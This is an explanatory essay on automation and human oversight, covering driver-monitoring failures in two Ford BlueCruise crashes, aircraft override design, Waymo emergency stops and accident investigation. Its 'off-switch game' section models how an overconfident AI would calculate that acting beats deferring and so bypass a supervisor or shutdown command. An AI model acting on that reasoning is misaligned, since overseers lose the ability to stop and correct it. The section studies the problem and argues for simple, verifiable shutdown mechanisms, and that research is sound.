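The argument starts with a designer who thinks people are unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which in practice are watching the automation and taking over when it goes wrong.

Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and overcorrects, so the process swings around its target. Bainbridge pointed out that an expert who has spent years watching a computer do this work may have become a beginner again. They also can't easily tell whether a strange response comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction.

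Knowledge fades as well, because people recall best what they use often. They also learn how a plant behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge worried that the supervisors of the time, who had once run their plants by hand, were relying on skills that their successors would never gain.

An operator also needs to know what the plant has been doing recently. People who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. A supervisor who has to act quickly on an alarm has no time to do this, and something has usually gone wrong by then, so the job demands more skill than normal.

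Bainbridge cited Mackworth's experiments, published in 1950, as evidence that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Operators therefore need an automatic alarm to detect rare faults, but someone then has to notice if the alarm fails. At FirstEnergy in 2003, operators took almost an hour and a half to notice that their alarm had failed. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

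Even an alert supervisor may be unable to judge what the automation is doing. A company installs a computer to make certain decisions faster than a person can, using more data. The supervisor therefore can't check those decisions as they happen, only whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". A good controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. For example, if a car's engine is slowly losing power, cruise control keeps opening the throttle, and the speed stays steady until the throttle is fully open.

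Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

### What experiments have found

Bainbridge's paper reports no experiment of its own, but others have tested parts of the argument. Strauch cites work by Wickens and Kessel, who found that people detected a system's failures better when controlling it by hand than when monitoring an automatic controller. The NTSB's report on the two Ford BlueCruise crashes of 2024 cites decades of research on complacency, in which an operator relies on automation without monitoring it properly. This research includes a 1993 study by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh.

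The NTSB's review cites evidence that people often miss hazards when hazards are rare. Wolfe and colleagues (2019) showed people very short clips of driving scenes, half of which contained a hazard. Younger viewers needed about a quarter of a second to reach 80 per cent accuracy, and older viewers needed a little under half a second. In a later study by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), only 1 per cent of the scenes contained a hazard, and viewers missed sudden, obvious hazards in 57 per cent of trials. A stationary car in the middle of a fast, quiet highway is probably much rarer than the hazards in that study.

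Looking away also slows drivers' responses after they look back. In a driving simulator, Horrey and Wickens (2007) occasionally created a hazard about 2.5 seconds ahead, but only once the driver had looked back at the road. After glances inside the car of less than 1.1 seconds, drivers responded in 1.5 seconds on average and never crashed. After glances of more than 1.6 seconds, they took 2 seconds, which left about half a second to brake or steer, and they crashed more often.

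The people in these three experiments watched clips or drove by hand, so the results don't show how long a driver takes to take back control from automation. Taking back control is probably harder than the results suggest, because a driver who is already steering has less to do before responding.

Studies on real roads have found that drivers using partial automation look away for longer than drivers steering by hand, and spend more time on things like phones. Reagan and colleagues (2025) found considerably more of this behaviour with newer systems that steer for longer without interruption than with older systems from the same manufacturer. Owners also vary in what they think their cars can do. In a survey of owners of three makes, the share who were comfortable treating their system as fully self-driving ranged from 12 to 52 per cent.

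According to the NTSB, drivers learn from experience that the car handles some conditions well, such as a straight road with little traffic, and they watch less closely there. The car does handle those conditions on nearly every journey. Some drivers who do see a hazard still wait for the car to deal with it.

### Five seconds in San Antonio

On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling on Interstate 10 in San Antonio at 75 mph (120 km/h), with Ford's BlueCruise system steering and controlling the speed. A Honda had stopped in the same lane. The NTSB could not establish why, but the Honda's driver was very drunk. The road was straight and lit, and an attentive driver could have seen the Honda from about 400 metres, or 12 seconds, away. A driver ahead of the Ford saw it and changed lanes. The Ford did not brake, and the collision killed the Honda's driver.

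The car was unlikely to stop by itself. Ford had designed its adaptive cruise control to ignore stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph (105 km/h), because at long range the software can mistake a sign or a bridge for a car and brake unnecessarily. Automatic emergency braking was on, but it required the radar and camera together to detect an obstacle with high confidence, which Ford did not expect current systems to do at night and at highway speed. Detecting a stationary car was therefore left to the driver, as one of Bainbridge's leftover tasks. The owner's manual did not tell drivers about the 65 mph limit.

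A camera on the steering column tracked the driver's gaze to check that the driver was doing this task. If the driver looked away from the road for 5 continuous seconds, the car displayed a warning, usually with a chime. If the driver kept looking away, the warnings became more urgent, and eventually the car braked. But looking back at the road for just 0.2 seconds normally restarted the count.

The driver was following directions to a charging station on the car's central screen. The camera system recorded where he looked in the last 5 seconds:

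| Looking at | Duration | Warning count at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | 1.4 seconds | at least 1.4 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds | 0 |
| Screen | 1.6 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds | 0 |
| Screen | 1.0 second | 1.0 second |
| Road | 0.2 seconds | 0, then impact |

He looked at the screen for 4 of the 5 seconds, but the count never reached 5, so he got no warning. The software classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

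The time since a driver last glanced at the road is a poor proxy for attention. A driver who repeatedly looked away for 4.8 seconds and back for 0.2 seconds would spend 96 per cent of the time looking away without triggering a warning. At 75 mph, the car would travel 160 metres each time the driver looked away.

The system did detect this driver's longer looks at the screen. It warned him with a message and a chime 29 seconds before the crash and again at 8 seconds, when the Honda was in view about 270 metres ahead. The warnings didn't escalate, so he presumably looked up each time, but he went back to the screen. He later told Ford that he was "definitely paying attention to the road". He may have believed this, since he had looked at the road three times in those last few seconds.

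### Would a stricter monitor have helped?

To earn the top rating from Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates cars for safety, a car must have a monitoring system that warns drivers when they look away from the road for 3 seconds in a row, or for a total of 10 seconds within any 30-second period. The total resets only when the driver looks at the road for 2 seconds.

The San Antonio driver's recorded looks away from the road add up to between 10 and 13 of the last 30 seconds before the crash. The NTSB estimates 14 to 20 seconds, well over Euro NCAP's limit. It added the 4 seconds in the table to the two longer looks that triggered the warnings, each of which lasted at least 5 and possibly 8 seconds. But the first warning came 29 seconds before the crash, so most of the look that triggered it happened before the 30-second period began, and the lower total leaves that part out. The true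 total could be higher than 10 to 13 seconds because the gaze record does not cover the whole period.

The 10-second rule might therefore have triggered a warning only just before impact, or not at all if he had looked at the road for 2 seconds after the first warning. The 3-second rule would more certainly have made a difference, by bringing the second warning forward to at least 10 seconds before the crash. That would have been enough time to stop or change lanes, but the 8 seconds he actually had were also enough.

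A driver who keeps switching between a screen and the road can miss a hazard without ever looking away for long. The Ford's timer could not detect that pattern, which is a reason to count repeated glances even apart from this crash.

### A phone in front of the road

The second crash happened eight days later, at 3:16 a.m. on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A car had broken down in the left lane, and another driver had stopped behind it to help. A Mach-E using BlueCruise hit them at 72 mph (116 km/h), killing the drivers of both stopped cars.

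The monitoring system recorded that the Ford's driver had looked through the windscreen throughout the last 5 seconds, and classified her as attentive with high confidence. But a photograph the system's camera took 2 seconds before impact shows her holding a dark, rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel, which the NTSB concluded was probably a phone.

To test this explanation, investigators had one of their own people sit in the same position in another Mach-E and look at a phone held between his eyes and the road. The system recorded that he was looking through the windscreen, whether he held the phone upright or sideways. The camera faced him from the steering column, so it could measure the direction of his gaze but could not detect that the phone was blocking his view of the road.

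The Philadelphia driver received one warning, 26 seconds before the crash. She may then have raised the phone to avoid another. The NTSB suggests something like this, but it could not interview her or examine the phone.

Alcohol and speed make it harder to say how much the automation contributed. The NTSB estimates that her blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice Pennsylvania's legal limit of 0.08, and cannabis may have impaired her further. Ford had not designed the monitoring system to detect impairment. She was also driving at 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. The stationary cars would have been in view for about 5 seconds at her speed and almost 8 at 45 mph, though another car may have blocked her view for part of that time. The Ford's collision warning and emergency braking would also have been more likely to help at the lower speed.

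A drunk driver at that speed might well have crashed even without BlueCruise. The San Antonio crash is better evidence that supervision itself can fail, because the driver knew the system well and police found no sign that he had been drinking.

### What the NTSB asked for and how Ford replied

The NTSB (2026) sent its recommendations in April and asked for replies within 90 days. It wants NHTSA to require driver monitoring in every new car with partial automation. These systems should add up short glances away from the road over a longer period, distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone in front of it, and warn drivers early enough to minimize the time they spend looking away. The NTSB asked Ford to make the same changes in its new cars.

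The NTSB also asked Ford to change what BlueCruise permits. Drivers can use it with emergency braking switched off, and can set an optional speed-limit-following feature to allow speeds 20 mph above the limit. The NTSB wants emergency braking to stay on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and wants the speed tolerance to depend on the road and on what the system can handle. It asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines covering all manufacturers.

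Since July 2026, the European Union has required all new cars to include a system that warns distracted drivers. The United States has no equivalent standard, though NHTSA is doing research that could lead to one.

Ford said it would give the recommendations "serious consideration" and pointed out that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" (Skores, 2026, *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). That is a fair description of the hardware, but the warning timer restarted after 0.2 seconds because Ford had designed it to, and that specification was faulty.

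Before Ford released BlueCruise, some drivers testing such systems stopped watching the road or failed to respond to warnings, according to Ford's own documents from 2018 and 2019, cited in The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More*. In one early trial using General Motors' rival system, 80 per cent of participants missed important cues when the system disengaged, and a quarter thought the car could steer itself without lane markings, as Jacobs reports in *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes*. Ford says it then improved the displays and messages, and that it has found no sign of confusion among customers since launch. Clearer messages can correct a misunderstanding, but the NTSB did not think the San Antonio driver had misunderstood anything.

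### Better monitoring, less automation or no supervisor

Better driver monitoring is the easiest remedy to add to existing designs. Cameras are a clear improvement on the older method, which infers attention from the force of the driver's hands on the wheel. In a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes and had detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds. But cameras measure only where the eyes point, so they can't detect a driver who is staring at the road and thinking about something else.

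Drivers may also get used to warnings. In a recent study of cars that require hands on the wheel, drivers let go long enough to trigger the first warning once every 3.2 miles on average. They probably took hold of the wheel again after each warning, but they clearly didn't learn from the warnings to keep holding it.

Another remedy is to give the driver more to do. Some systems let the driver and the car steer together, and keep the car in its lane less precisely. Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024) found that this improves drivers' engagement, partly because drivers can feel that the steering is imperfect. Shared steering works only if drivers keep their hands on the wheel, so a manufacturer would have to give up hands-free driving to use it. Bainbridge similarly suggested that operators in industrial plants could take manual control for a short period in every shift.

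Giving up some automation might not make driving much less safe. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, compared Nissans and BMWs that had partial automation with the same or similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features, such as emergency braking. The partly automated cars did not have lower crash rates. The cars dated from 2013 to 2019, before BlueCruise, so a newer system might do better.

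Ford told The Wall Street Journal that its technology is safer than unassisted driving "if drivers pay attention". Drivers had covered a billion hands-free miles by the autumn of 2026, according to Dnistran's *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*. Mileage alone can't show that the system is safer. That would require comparing its crash rate with that of similar unassisted drivers on similar roads. Ford's claim also assumes that drivers pay attention, but they tend to pay less attention when driving is partially automated.

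The remaining option is to stop relying on a supervisor, at least in an emergency. Bainbridge argued that when a failure develops within seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable. If engineers can't provide such a response and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

Emergency braking is the obvious candidate for a safeguard in cars that doesn't depend on the driver's attention. From September 2029, a US rule will require it on most new cars. The system must avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, and must at least activate at speeds up to 90 mph. The NTSB calculated that in a crash like the one in San Antonio, a car travelling at 74 mph that started braking 146 feet (45 metres) before the obstacle would hit it at about 39 mph. The risk of serious or fatal injury would fall from about 76 per cent to less than 1 per cent,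 even if the driver never looked up. But the rule doesn't require that much braking above 62 mph, and a system sensitive enough to provide it may also brake more often for bridges and signs.

Fully driverless cars have no supervisor who can become inattentive, but their software has to handle every situation that a supervisor would have caught. The Cruise taxi that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco had nobody on board who could have kept it from moving.

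Ford's second-generation BlueCruise, planned for a new electric pickup, will drive from a highway's entrance ramp to its exit ramp and handle merges and interchanges, but the driver will still have to supervise it, according to Levin's *Ford Is Coming For Tesla FSD. So Is Everyone Else*. If it makes fewer mistakes than the current version, drivers will have less reason to expect mistakes and less practice correcting them.

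## Override: who has the last word

A driver or pilot who notices a mistake still needs a way to stop it. An override is any action that stops, limits or replaces what an automated control system is doing. Designers decide in advance how much an override can do, based on a guess about whether the operator or the system is more likely to be wrong.

| Design | Example | What the designer assumes |
|---|---|---|
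| A limit the operator cannot pass | An Airbus A320 will not bank beyond 67 degrees, however far the pilot moves the stick | Near the limit, the pilot is more likely to be wrong than the sensors |
| A limit that yields to extra force | A Boeing 777's control wheel resists beyond about 35 degrees of bank, but the pilot can turn it further | A pilot who drifts past the limit is probably mistaken, but one who pushes hard probably has a reason |
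| Automatic disconnection when the operator acts | Pressing the brake pedal disengages cruise control | The driver means to take over and is ready to |
| A separate cut-off switch | Two switches shut off the electric trim on a 737 MAX | The automation can be wrong without detecting it, and the pilot can tell which part to switch off |
| An emergency stop | A red button halts a factory robot | Stopping is safer than continuing, whatever has gone wrong |

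An emergency stop is the easiest override to use because the operator doesn't have to diagnose anything. But it suits only machines that are safe when they stop, which rules out an airliner in flight.

Pizziol and colleagues list three known kinds of poor interaction between crews and autopilots. One is a design in which a pilot's action has no effect. Such designs don't always cause trouble, but they become dangerous when the pilot also gets no clear sign of this.

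### Airbus and Boeing

Flight-envelope protection keeps an aircraft within safe speeds, angles and loads. On the A320 and later Airbus airliners, the pilot's stick sends a request to computers, which move the control surfaces. In normal operation the computers limit the load to 2.5 times gravity and keep the wing just short of a stall, even if the pilot pulls the stick fully back. The Boeing 777 also has computers between the pilot and the control surfaces, but the pilot can exceed their limits by applying enough force to the controls.

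A pilot who suddenly sees a hillside ahead in the Airbus can pull the stick all the way back at once and get nearly all the lift available without stalling. In the Boeing, the pilot has to judge by feel how far to pull, but can exceed the normal load limit, risking damage to the aircraft, if that is needed to avoid the hill.

Individual flights support both designs. In January 2009 an A320 lost power in both engines after hitting birds over New York. The captain landed it on the Hudson River, and everyone survived. American investigators found that the protection had let him pull the stick fully back without risking a stall. In February 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747, which had no such protection, fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific. The crew recovered, but loads of about five times gravity damaged the aircraft. A hard limit of 2.5 times gravity would have made that recovery slower,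 perhaps too slow. But an aircraft with Airbus's protection would probably not have rolled out of control.

A hard limit also depends on its sensors. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze in similar positions after take-off from Bilbao. The computers rejected the good sensor, and the stall protection pushed the nose down. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet. The captain levelled it by pulling on his stick, but had to keep pulling until the crew disabled the protection by switching off one of the air data units. The switch was not meant for this, and the crew had to work out its use in flight.

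The crash of Air France flight 447 is often cited in this argument, though it provides little evidence on whether a hard limit is better than a soft one. The Airbus A330 stalled and fell into the Atlantic in June 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, and the computers had already dropped the stall protection because they no longer had reliable airspeed data. The crash is therefore evidence about what happens when protection disappears.

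There are too few accidents to compare designs by accident rate, though that would be fairer than comparing anecdotes. Suppose one design has a fatal accident every 10 million flights and the other is 20 per cent safer. Telling them apart with 95 per cent confidence would take roughly 170 accidents with the worse design, or 1.7 billion flights. The world's airlines make about 40 million flights a year. Even with enough flights, the difference might come from the airlines, the routes or the pilots' training.

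### Nagoya, 1994

The autopilot of the older Airbus A300 had an override problem of a different kind. On the evening of 26 April 1994, a China Airlines A300 was approaching Nagoya, Japan, with 271 people on board and the first officer flying by hand. The accident took about 100 seconds:

| Time from the first error | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | At about 1,000 feet, the first officer accidentally triggers the go-around lever, which selects the mode for abandoning a landing. Thrust rises and the aircraft levels off |
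| 5 seconds | The captain notices and tells him to disengage it |
| 13 seconds | The crew engages the autopilot, which is still in go-around mode and tries to climb |
| Next 20 seconds or so | The first officer pushes the column to get back down to the approach path. The autopilot moves the stabiliser from 5.3 to 12.3 degrees nose-up, close to its limit |
| 44 seconds | The crew disconnects the autopilot, but the stabiliser stays where it is |
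| 52 seconds | At about 570 feet, a function that guards against stalling applies full thrust |
| 58 seconds | The captain takes over and soon tries to climb away |
| 100 seconds | The aircraft hits the ground |

Pushing the column moved the elevators nose-down, and the autopilot then used the stabiliser to bring the nose back up. The more the first officer pushed, the further the stabiliser moved. For a while the two roughly cancelled out, so the aircraft kept descending and the crew had little sign of how far out of trim it was.

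The full thrust applied by the stall-prevention function upset that balance, because engines mounted below the wings push the nose up. The elevators could no longer hold it down. The nose rose to more than 50 degrees, the aircraft stalled at about 1,700 feet, and 264 people died.

At the start, the crew could easily have let the aircraft climb and tried the landing again, or disconnected the autopilot with the button on the control wheel before it moved the stabiliser. Japan's investigators concluded that the pilots did not sufficiently understand the change of mode or how to override the autopilot, and that unclear descriptions in Airbus's manual had contributed. The captain repeatedly told the first officer to push harder. This fits a pattern described by Pizziol and colleagues, known as perseveration, in which people caught in a conflict focus mostly on it and neglect the basic flight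 instruments.

Rosenkrans quotes the FAA's later view that "conflicting actions taken by the flight crew and the airplane's autopilot" contributed to the accident. Crews had survived three similar conflicts between 1985 and 1991, and in June 1993 Airbus offered a modification that disconnects the autopilot in go-around mode if a pilot pushes the column with more than about 15 kilograms (33 pounds) of force. It works only above 400 feet, presumably so that an accidental push can't disconnect the autopilot close to the ground. The modification was optional, and China Airlines had not yet installed it. French and American regulators made it compulsory later in 1994.

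The modification made the autopilot treat a hard push on the controls as the pilot's decision to take over. Previously, it had trimmed against the push as if it were a gust of wind.

In 2006 the United States amended its autopilot rules to require that a pilot's pushing against the autopilot not create a hazard. The FAA guidance that Rosenkrans describes adds that crews may need an audible alert, which some specialists call "bark before bite", when the autopilot is holding a sustained command or nearing its design limits. At Nagoya, an alert that the stabiliser was moving against the pilot's push would have exposed the conflict while the aircraft was still high enough for the crew to correct it.

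### Katy, 2026

Letting a person's force on the controls override the system works badly when that force doesn't reflect what the person wants. On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 was travelling along a residential street with a 30 mph speed limit in Katy, Texas. The street ends at a junction where through traffic must turn right. The car went straight on at more than 70 mph (113 km/h) and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside.

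The driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's partial driving automation. He then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100 per cent, according to data from the car cited in the NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026). The local news site Covering Katy reports that Tesla had disclosed much the same four days after the crash.

The driver had told police that the self-driving software was on. This doesn't contradict the data, because a system can be engaged and overridden at the same time, as Degani's cruise control was while his foot was on the accelerator. Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) is a fair reading of what made the car go so fast. But the preliminary report doesn't explain why the driver pressed the pedal, and the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

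A pedal sensor can't detect why the accelerator is pressed. A deliberate press, a foot on the wrong pedal and an unconscious driver slumped forward can all produce a reading of 100 per cent. Designers let the accelerator override the automation because the automation may slow the car for no good reason with a lorry close behind, and the driver then needs to speed up at once. This design assumes that whoever presses the pedal is conscious and intends to accelerate.

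A designer could require more evidence of intent before allowing extreme actions. Some cars already cut power when a driver floors the accelerator from a standstill with a wall just ahead, on the assumption that the driver has pressed the wrong pedal. A car with partial automation engaged could also cap its speed at, for example, 20 mph above the posted limit until the driver switches the automation off completely. In Katy, that would have limited the car to 50 mph, with about half the energy of a car at 70, though the impact might still have been fatal. But if the car's map had the wrong speed limit, the cap could hold back a driver who urgently needed to accelerate.

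At Nagoya, the automation kept working against a pilot who was pushing on purpose, while in Katy it gave way to a press that may not have been deliberate. A single rule about force can't handle both cases, because they differ in what the person intended. Designers therefore have to look for other signs of intent, such as whether the action makes sense where the vehicle is.

### Stopping a car with nobody at the wheel

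A driverless taxi has no operator on board to override it, so remote staff and police have to intervene. Waymo, which runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, has staff who look at the sensor data when a car gets stuck. According to InsideEVs, they can't steer the car with a joystick, but they can suggest a route, which it then attempts. If that fails, Waymo may send someone to fetch the car. In August 2025, a California Highway Patrol officer had to take over a Waymo and get it off Interstate 280 after a grass fire closed the highway, The Almanac (2025) reported.

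Stopping a moving car is harder. In May 2026, a Waymo in California drove through the cones of a freeway construction zone with a couple on board and then sped up. In ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone*, one of them, Elliot Slade, said a patrol car chased them while an officer shouted "Stop Waymo". The car eventually left the freeway by itself. Waymo paused freeway rides, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars to fix the software.

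On 5 November 2026 three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, officers on Interstate 280 in San Francisco were holding back traffic so that debris could be cleared when a Waymo tried to get around them. Several officers blocked its path with their cars, and it then stayed behind with the other traffic, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*. The officers had in effect used the car's collision avoidance as an override. This works when police can get in front of the car, which the officer chasing Slade's car could not do.

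California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV said the new incidents had followed an earlier restriction and Waymo's own corrections, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The ban lasts until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. Kelety (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that Waymo also stopped selling freeway rides in its other markets, but continued testing there with people behind the wheel.

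The DMV could ban only freeway driving because of rules it had adopted in April. Previously it could only suspend or revoke a company's whole permit, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The same rules require that remote staff be able to immobilise a car in an emergency and, since July, that they answer emergency officials within 30 seconds. Officials can declare a zone off limits, and companies then have two minutes to direct their cars to leave it, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

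These times are reasonable for a car blocking a street, but long for one on a freeway. At 65 mph a car covers about 870 metres in 30 seconds and 3.5 kilometres in two minutes, so a Waymo heading into a construction zone would reach the workers before anyone answered the call.

Waymo replied that the construction zone encounters had not involved any injuries or collisions and that it was working with the state to resume freeway service. Its overall safety record is strong. Over 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, Waymo counted 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, against an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. At those rates, Waymo had about 180 injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had more than 1,000. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also counted fewer crashes for Waymo, with 1.28 per million miles over about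 50 million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

But Waymo's comparison uses human crash rates on ordinary streets and leaves out freeways. It also doesn't count cases where a car drives among construction workers without hitting one. The figures are a good reason to keep the cars on city streets, where California still allows them, but they provide very little evidence about whether the cars are safe around a freeway closure.

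### The off-switch game

The overrides described so far follow rules that a designer fixed in advance. If a learned controller can plan ahead and gets no reward while it is off, training might favour actions that keep people from switching it off. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, described a simple model of this problem, the off-switch game, and asked when a machine would do better by leaving the switch alone.

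The machine can take the one action available to it, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. Its objective is to do what the person wants, but it is uncertain what that is. Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Switching off is worth 0.

acting = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

deferring = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Deferring is worth more because an informed person allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. If *U* is the action's value to the person, the gain from deferring over the better of the other two choices is:

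gain = average of max(*U*, 0) − max(average of *U*, 0)

The gain from deferring is never negative, so a machine with this objective has no reason to disable its switch. The gain comes entirely from the machine's uncertainty. If the machine were sure that the action was worth 10, acting and deferring would both be worth 10, and the person's decision would add nothing.

The person can also be wrong. Suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad:

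deferring = 0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) + 0.2 × (−20) × *e* = 8 − 12*e*

At an error rate of one in three, deferring is worth 4, the same as acting. Above that rate, the machine would serve the person better by ignoring them. A supervisor who approves everything also brings the value down to 4, because all the bad actions go ahead. The supervisors Bainbridge described, who can't check a computer's decisions as it makes them, can do little more than approve them.

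An overconfident machine will bypass even a good supervisor. Suppose it puts the probability that the action is good at 99 per cent when the real figure is 80:

| | Real value | Machine's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Acting | 4.0 | 9.7 |
| Deferring to a person who is never wrong | 8.0 | 9.9 |
| Deferring to a person who is wrong 5% of the time | 7.4 | 9.4 |
| Deferring to a person who is wrong one time in three | 4.0 | 6.5 |

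If the supervisor is wrong 5 per cent of the time, the machine calculates a value of 9.7 for acting and 9.4 for deferring, so it acts. The real values are 4 for acting and 7.4 for deferring. With its mistaken odds, the machine would defer only to a supervisor who was wrong less than about 2 per cent of the time.

Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that programmers' mistakes can have the same effect. If they leave the true objective out of the possibilities the machine considers, the machine can become confident in a wrong one and lose its reason to obey a shutdown command. Carey argued for making shutdown depend on less, such as one small module that engineers can verify. This resembles the separate cut-off switch of ordinary engineering and the cooling controllers that Luo and colleagues tested, which had no setting that could move the switch. If the machine can't reach its switch, a designer doesn't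 have to rely on the game's explanation of why the machine might leave it alone.

The game also simplifies the person's job, because the machine waits for a decision and loses no points by waiting. If waiting lost more than the 4 points that approval gains in the example, asking for approval would be worse than acting without it, even with a perfect supervisor. Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish approval, in which a person must approve each action, from supervision, in which the system acts until a person intervenes. They recommend approval for high-consequence decisions, such as how to restore a service after a failure. An autopilot or a driverless car usually can't wait, so a supervisor has to notice a bad action and stop it after it has begun.

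### Whether an override is usable

An override has to be reachable during the emergency that calls for it. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights, and Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, according to the California State Assembly. Dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call. The mayor eventually called Waymo's chief executive. The power cut had also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), which weakened the connection remote staff needed to help the cars. A 30-second answering rule can address a shortage of staff, but not a car's loss of signal.

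People must also understand what an override does before they need it. The Nagoya crew had a disconnect button within reach but used it only after the autopilot had moved the stabiliser almost to its limit. A useful test would check whether ordinary pilots or police officers, without a briefing just beforehand, choose the right control when a system does something wrong. Engineers testing their own switch are poor subjects for this because they already know which one to press.

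The speed of an override depends on every step from noticing the problem to the machine's response. Designers can add up the time these steps take and compare the total with the time available. If a car is 10 seconds from a construction crew and the phone call to its remote operator can take 30, better operator training won't stop the car in time. The stop command has to come from something nearer, such as an officer's signal that the car recognises.

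Finally, the override has to leave the machine in a safe state. Disconnecting the autopilot at Nagoya left the stabiliser far out of position, and the cut-off switches on the 737 MAX leave the trim wherever the automation last put it. Driverless cars go into a "minimal risk condition", which for a Waymo means a controlled stop. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, has argued for years that the industry's definition of this condition needs a minimum standard. In a comment published by Stanford CIS, he writes that a system which simply pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably shouldn't count as fully able to manage without a driver. On a freeway, a car that obeys a stop command at once can end up stationary in front of traffic moving at 65 mph. It would be safer to command the car to leave the lane and then stop, but that works only if the software that has just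 misread the road can still find the shoulder.

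## How investigators assign causes

After an accident, investigators have to decide which of many failures to call its cause. At Nagoya they could have named the first officer's slip, the autopilot that trimmed against him, or the modification his airline had not installed. Their choice matters because they base their recommendations on it.

An accident report usually sets out findings, the facts the investigators consider established. It then gives a probable cause, a short statement of what they think caused the accident. Contributing factors are conditions that made the accident more likely or more severe. In the recommendations, investigators ask named organisations to make changes. Some investigators, such as the panel on the Iberian blackout, decline to single out one cause.

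Under Annex 13 to the international convention on civil aviation, the country where a crash happened normally leads the investigation. The investigation's sole aim is to prevent accidents, not "to apportion blame or liability", a rule that Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau (EAIB) quoted at the front of its report on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report B737* (2022). Investigators look for anything worth changing, including mistakes that broke no law, whereas a court decides who broke a legal duty and who must pay. Witnesses also have more reason to be frank if the interview won't determine their guilt.

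The two processes can lead to different conclusions about the same crash. In a 2021 settlement with victims' families, Boeing accepted sole liability for Ethiopian 302 and declared that neither the pilots nor the airline was at fault, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023). The settlement determined who would pay, but it is not evidence about whether the crew could have saved the aircraft.

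### The dispute over Ethiopian 302

The EAIB concluded that the probable cause was repeated nose-down commands from MCAS, which was acting on false angle-of-attack data, and called the activation "unrecoverable". All ten contributing factors it listed concern the design of MCAS or Boeing's safety analysis, alerts, training and advice.

The NTSB took part in the investigation because the aircraft was American-made, and the French agency BEA took part because Ethiopia had asked it to read the flight recorders. Both accepted the findings on MCAS but said the EAIB had neglected the crew's performance. Under Annex 13, a lead investigator who rejects another country's comments must append them to the final report if asked. The EAIB instead linked to outdated versions of the comments, and the NTSB (2022) took the "unusual step" of publishing its comments itself. The BEA (2023) did the same a week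 later.

According to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, the captain had 8,122 hours of flying experience, including 103 on the 737 MAX, and the first officer had 361 hours in total. The stall warning began just after lift-off. The captain engaged the autopilot on the third attempt, but it disconnected after 33 seconds. The engines stayed at take-off thrust throughout.

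When the flaps were up, MCAS moved the stabiliser from 4.6 units of trim to 2.1, and the captain trimmed back for only 2 seconds. MCAS then moved it to 0.4. The captain held the trim switch for 9 seconds, which brought the trim up to 2.3. About 40 seconds after MCAS first activated, the first officer suggested the cutout switches, and the captain agreed. The switches stopped MCAS but left the aircraft badly out of trim, and the first officer could not turn the manual trim wheel. After another two and a half minutes of pulling on the columns, the crew apparently switched the trim motor back on. MCAS activated again, and the aircraft dived.

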